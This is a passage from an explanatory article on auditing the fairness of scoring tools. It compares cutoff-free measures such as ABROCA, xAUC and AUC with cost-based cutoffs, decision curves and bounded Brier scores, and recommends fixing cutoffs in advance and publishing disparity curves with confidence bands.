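| Share of cutoffs that pass | How often the tool would meet the four-fifths rule | 55% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Largest gap in selection rates | 20 points |
| Wasserstein distance | Average gap in selection rates | 7.3 points |
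| ABROCA | Difference in how well the tool separates capable from incapable people within each group | 0.12 |
| xAUC difference | Whether capable people in one group are more likely to lose out to incapable people in the other | 0.16 |

### What these measures miss

The four measures based on selection rates can give the same result for a biased tool as for one that correctly finds one group better qualified. ABROCA and xAUC can also miss problems, but not the same ones. In the chest X-ray example, the reference group's healthy patients had an average score of 0 and its ill patients 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares that group with two others.

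| Second group | Average score, healthy and ill | ABROCA | xAUC difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores throughout | −0.3 and 1.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Healthy and ill closer together | 0.3 and 1.2 | 0.12 | 0 |

If everyone in a group scores 0.3 lower, the ROC curves coincide and ABROCA is zero, but a shared cutoff would miss more of that group's ill patients. If the group's healthy and ill patients score closer together, a shared cutoff of 0.75 gives the group more false alarms and more missed illness (33% of each instead of 23%). The group's ill patients are more likely to rank below the reference group's healthy patients, and its healthy patients are more likely, by the same amount, to rank above the reference group's ill patients. These two disadvantages cancel, so the xAUC difference is zero. *Is Your Model "MADD"?*, a study of models that predict success in online courses, likewise concludes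 that equal predictive performance doesn't guarantee fair outcomes.

Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data and found similar AUCs within each race, 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. The xAUCs, which compare defendants across races, were further apart. When a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81% of the time. This gap shows who bears the errors, but it doesn't prove a double standard. The gap is even larger for the earlier fraud tool, whose probabilities were exactly right in both groups. That tool ranks a fraudulent file from group A above an honest one from group B 61% of the time, and a fraudulent file from B above an honest one from A 90% of the time (counting ties as half).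 Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when groups reoffend at different rates, calling an xAUC difference unfair requires a further moral assumption.

Opposite gaps can also cancel when an auditor averages them with their signs. For the two groups that both averaged 50 but had standard deviations of 6 and 14, the average signed gap between selection rates is zero, because the wide group is behind at low cutoffs and ahead at high ones. The Wasserstein distance ignores signs and gives 6.4 points, and the largest gap is 19 points. The gaps don't cancel in the average impact ratio either, because a group's ratio never exceeds 1, so both groups average below 1.

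A distance that ignores signs can't be negative, so chance can only push it above zero, and even a perfectly fair tool will show some distance in a finite sample. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) found that ABROCA is skewed toward large values when samples are small and the groups' AUCs are similar. An auditor can account for this by shuffling the group labels many times, recalculating ABROCA each time, and checking how often the shuffled value exceeds the real one. In simulations of this test, *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* found that 1,000 cases gave 80% power only when the groups' AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. When one group made up 90% of the data, power was low even with 2,000 cases.

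A more basic problem is that an average over all cutoffs includes many that nobody would use. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the average impact ratio is 0.84, almost the same as the ratio at the median (0.85), so an auditor who uses the average still misses the ratio of 0.70 for the top 10%. Filippi and colleagues found four settings where the median and the company's real cutoff disagreed, and the average impact ratio agreed with the real cutoff in only two of them.

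Their formula lets an auditor give more weight to likely cutoffs, and they say good weights can greatly improve the measure. If the employer with the twenty applicants has time for four to eight interviews, the impact ratio averages 0.57 over those five cutoffs, and the tool fails at all of them.

These measures weight cutoffs differently, which is easy to overlook. The average impact ratio gives equal weight to every number of hires, while the Wasserstein distance gives equal weight to every point on the scale. A vendor who rescaled all the scores to fit between 40 and 60 would reduce the Wasserstein distance by four-fifths without changing anyone's rank.

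Other measures that don't use a cutoff also require arbitrary choices. One approach estimates how much more common each score is in one group than in another, which requires a statistical model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) used several such methods to measure the fairness of 22 prediction models on each of three data sets. Some pairs of methods ranked the models almost identically, but others had correlations of 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 on the three data sets, so an auditor's choice of method could change which model looked fairest.

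### The dispute over AUC

Critics of AUC, the most familiar measure that covers every cutoff, object to how it weights the cutoffs. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that when a model's scores are calibrated, its AUC reflects the average loss from its errors over many cutoffs, with weights that depend on how the model's own scores are distributed. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain why these weights are a problem in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. How bad it is to miss a cancer shouldn't depend on which model a hospital is testing, but under AUC, a model whose scores cluster around 0.1 is evaluated mostly as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, while one whose scores cluster around 0.5 is evaluated mostly as if the two were equally bad.

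AUC still has a clear meaning as the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, and it requires no assumption about how harmful each kind of error is. Flores, Schiff and colleagues consider it appropriate when a fixed number of people will be selected but the auditor doesn't yet know how many. It is less useful for choosing a model to use at a particular cutoff. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten people, five of whom are true positives.

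| Model | People in order, lowest score to highest | AUC | Accuracy at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | − − − + − + − + + + | 0.88 | 80% |
| D | − − − − + + + + − + | 0.84 | 90% |

Model C has the higher AUC, but D makes fewer errors. D's only mistake is a negative with the second-highest score, which lowers its AUC greatly because that negative ranks above four positives. C can find three positives without a false alarm, compared with one for D. If a false positive is more than twice as bad as a miss, C's errors do less total harm. The better model can depend on how harmful each kind of error is whenever two models' ROC curves cross, as these do. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a study of criminal risk tools, notes that such crossings are common.

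Government agencies have drawn conclusions from AUC that it doesn't support. The US Department of Justice uses PATTERN to estimate whether people leaving federal prison will be rearrested or returned to custody, and the estimate affects who can earn credits toward earlier release. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that PATTERN's developers called it "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUC was about 15% higher. In 2020 the department called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. The COMPAS and fraud examples show why nearly equal AUCs don't establish neutrality. The department has also changed PATTERN's cutoffs several times, partly to reduce racial disparities. AUC can't show whether those changes reduced the disparities, because it stays the same when the cutoffs change.

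AUC also doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, but the reliability of a "high-risk" label does. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that with an AUC of about 0.70, such a label is right about 70% of the time if 50% of the population reoffends, 25% if 10% do, and 10% if 3% do. The last two figures are, if anything, too high, because a cutoff that is right 70% of the time at a base rate of 50% would be right only 21% and 7% of the time at the lower rates.

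Baker, who co-created ABROCA, defends AUC with Bosch and other colleagues in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024). They reply that most of these failures come from relying on any single number. They also object to judging AUC by accuracy, which counts all errors equally and is misleading when one outcome is rare. The costs in the example of C and D confirm that they are right about accuracy. But Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' main objection still holds, because someone has to choose a cutoff, and a high AUC can make that choice look like a technical afterthought. The two sides nearly agree on what to do. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial AUC, which covers only the relevant part of the ROC curve, and point out that a model that works well over a range of cutoffs is safer than one known to work at only one, because real data change.

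In privacy tests, the relevant part of the ROC curve can be very small. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that try to discover whether a person's record was in a model's training data. They argued that testers should measure how many records the attacks identify at very low false positive rates, rather than average accuracy or AUC.

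Comparing AUCs can lead an auditor to worry about the wrong attack. An attack that recognizes 1% of the training records with certainty and guesses at random about the rest has an AUC of 0.505, which looks harmless, but it exposes 10,000 people in a data set of a million. Another attack, whose scores are normally distributed and slightly higher for training records than for others, has an AUC of 0.60. At a cutoff that wrongly flags one in 1,000 people outside the training data, the first attack identifies 1.1% of the training records and the second only 0.3%.

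### A cutoff that follows from costs

If we know how bad each error is, we can calculate the cutoff instead of choosing it. As with hiring, the best cutoff is the probability at which the two options cost the same on average. If unnecessary treatment costs *F* and failing to treat an ill patient costs *M*, this is

*t* = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment, the cutoff *t* is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Doctors who use this cutoff treat everyone with at least a 10% chance of illness, even though up to nine in ten of the patients near the cutoff don't need treatment.

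Rearranging the formula gives *F*/*M* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so a cutoff also reveals how its user weighs the two errors. Vickers and Elkin used this in 2006 to develop decision curve analysis, a method for judging medical tests by their net benefit. For *n* patients,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / *n*.

At a cutoff of 0.1, each false positive offsets one-ninth of a true positive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and a hospital can choose between two yes-or-no tests. Test 1 flags 300 patients, 80 of whom are ill, and Test 2 flags 500, 92 of whom are ill. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients, which is always zero if nobody is treated.

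| How much worse a miss is | Cutoff | Test 1 | Test 2 | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | 25 | −10 | −125 |
| 9 times | 10% | 56 | 47 | 0 |
| 19 times | 5% | 68 | 71 | 53 |
| 99 times | 1% | 78 | 88 | 91 |

No statistic can show which test is better without information about how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, using Test 2 does more harm than treating nobody. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the hospital should skip both tests and treat everyone.

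Researchers who report only accuracy are also assuming that false positives and false negatives are equally bad, because accuracy ranks models the same way as net benefit at a cutoff of 0.5. Flores, Schiff and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions at two of them, a leading machine-learning conference and one on fairness, where more than half of the relevant papers used it. Few of those researchers can have believed that both errors were equally bad in their application.

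Basing a cutoff on the losses from wrong decisions doesn't justify whatever disparity it produces, and the size of those losses depends on whose are counted. Rejecting a good applicant may be a minor loss to an employer who has another available, but the applicant loses a job.

The formula requires accurate probabilities, and most hiring scores from 0 to 100 are not. The auditor would first have to convert the scores to probabilities using outcome data, then check that the probabilities are accurate in every group. If a capacity limit determines how many people are selected, the auditor should skip the calculation and use the selection rate the limit implies.

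### Evaluating a plausible range

People rarely agree on an exact cost ratio, but they can often agree on a range. Flores, Schiff and colleagues propose averaging the cost of a model's errors only over the cutoffs in that range. Let *y* be 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for everyone else, and let *s* be the model's estimated probability. The auditor replaces any value below the bottom of the range, *a*, with *a*, and any value above the top, *b*, with *b*. Writing [*s*] and [*y*] for the results, the average cost per person is

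(mean of (*y* − [*s*])² − mean of (*y* − [*y*])²) / (2(*b* − *a*)).

(The published formula leaves out the 2, which doesn't affect comparisons between models.) If the cutoffs range from 5% to 20%, probabilities of 30% and 90% count the same, because both lead to treatment at every cutoff in that range. Without limits on the range, the formula gives half the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are. The ordinary Brier score therefore gives as much weight to cutoffs around 90% as to those around 10%, even if no doctor would wait for 90% certainty before treating a patient.

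Flores, Schiff and colleagues tested this on predictions of breast cancer risk. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to prevent the disease, but experts disagree about how high a woman's risk should be to justify taking it. Published cutoffs include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The researchers compared three ordinary models with one they adjusted to perform well around 2%.

| Measure (lower is better) | Three ordinary models | Adjusted model |
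|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all cutoffs | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

The adjusted model was the worst over all cutoffs but the best over the range that doctors use, 1.66% to 3%, where its score was 18% lower than the others'. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers moderately changed the limits of the range. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score, which covers all cutoffs, would therefore have rejected the model that best suits its decision. However, the adjusted model was built for a cutoff of 2%, so its advantage in this range isn't surprising, and the comparison uses only one data set and gives no margin of error.

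### When people dispute the costs

Any choice of cutoff implies a judgment about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue. Critics of cutoffs based on an explicit ratio often object that nobody can say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. This objection is serious, but it applies to every cutoff. A court that detains everyone with at least a 20% risk of reoffending is acting as if a missed reoffender were four times as bad as a needless detention, and leaving that ratio unstated makes it harder to challenge.

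An auditor also doesn't need to know exactly how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Test 2 finds 12 more ill patients than Test 1 but raises 188 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who thinks the ratio is 5 and a patient group that thinks it is 12 disagree about values, but both should choose Test 1. If the patient group instead thinks it is 30, it should choose Test 2, and the two sides need to settle only whether the ratio is above or below about 16.

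An auditor can find a plausible range of cutoffs by ruling out those that are too low or too high. Flores, Schiff and colleagues call a cutoff too low if the harm of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would demand that much certainty before acting. This works less well when one error could be catastrophic. People might reasonably think that missing a dangerous AI output is 100 to 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives cutoffs from about 1% down to 0.01%. An average over evenly spaced cutoffs would then mostly reflect those near 1%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues offer a version based on log loss that spaces the odds evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold change in how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm gets about the same weight. But few models' probabilities are trustworthy at one in 10,000, and changing the formula doesn't make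 them more accurate.

People can also weigh the harms of a decision differently. Treatment for prostate cancer, for example, can cause erectile dysfunction, which matters more to some patients than to others. The statistician Frank Harrell, on a page for Vanderbilt University Medical Center, argues that the model should therefore output a risk, and that the cutoff should be chosen when the decision is made, so that it can reflect the person's own preferences. An auditor of such a model has no single cutoff to use and has to cover the range that patients would choose.

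### What to fix in advance and what to publish

A good reason for a cutoff is more convincing if the auditor gives it before seeing the results. Searching for the best-performing cutoff raises the rate of false alarms, and the cutoffs found this way rarely hold up in later studies. Harrell cites a review that found 19 different cutoffs for one breast cancer marker, some of which researchers had used only because they worked best in one data set. Twelve studies of another marker used twelve different cutoffs. The clinical recommendations included neither marker.

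Before scoring anyone, the auditor can write down the main cutoff, the plausible range, the pass line and the reasons for each. The audit stability protocol already calls for a similar list of chips and software, so the cutoffs could go in the same document. Publishing a dated copy would also make it harder for a company to look for a flattering cutoff afterward, which is a form of fairness hacking.

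The auditor can then publish the disparity curve over the chosen range. Suppose an employer expects to interview between 10% and 30% of applicants, and the auditor has scores for 2,000 people in each of two groups. The results might look like this.

| Share interviewed | Impact ratio | 95% confidence interval | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.93 | fail |
| 15% | 0.79 | 0.68 to 0.92 | fail |
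| 20% | 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.92 | pass |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.92 | pass |

The tool selects one group less often across the whole range of cutoffs, since none of the intervals includes 1. The observed ratio drops below 0.8 when the employer interviews fewer than about 17% of applicants, so an auditor who used only a 15% cutoff would report a fail, and one who used only a 20% cutoff would report a pass. But every interval includes 0.8, so the sample is too small to show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule at any of these cutoffs. If the true ratio at 10% is 0.77, an audit would need more than 40,000 people per group to show reliably that the ratio is below 0.8.

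These intervals are accurate for one cutoff at a time. A reader who scans the curve for its lowest point is comparing many cutoffs, so the auditor should also publish a wider band that covers the whole curve. The auditor can resample the data with replacement thousands of times, recalculate the curve each time, and widen the band until it contains 95% of the recalculated curves from end to end.

The steps differ greatly in cost.

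| Step | Cost to the auditor | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how people use the scores | Interviews and access to records | Auditing a cutoff that nobody uses |
| Fix the cutoff and range in advance | Almost nothing, but no freedom to change them later | Searching for a significant or flattering result |
| Plot the disparity curve | Little computing, but requires the original scores | Hiding a reversal or a change of verdict |
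| Add a confidence band | More computing, and often a larger sample | Mistaking chance for an effect of the cutoff |
| Estimate the costs of errors | Outcome data, accurate probabilities and consultation with the people affected | Assuming without argument that all errors are equally bad |

Estimating how much harm each kind of error does takes by far the most work, and it is often unnecessary. If the verdict is the same at every cutoff that anyone defends, the auditor doesn't have to settle how harmful the errors are. Plotting the curve takes so little work that an auditor who has the scores has little excuse for leaving it out. Getting the scores can be harder. If a vendor releases only passes and fails, the auditor can plot only one point on the curve, at a cutoff the vendor chose.
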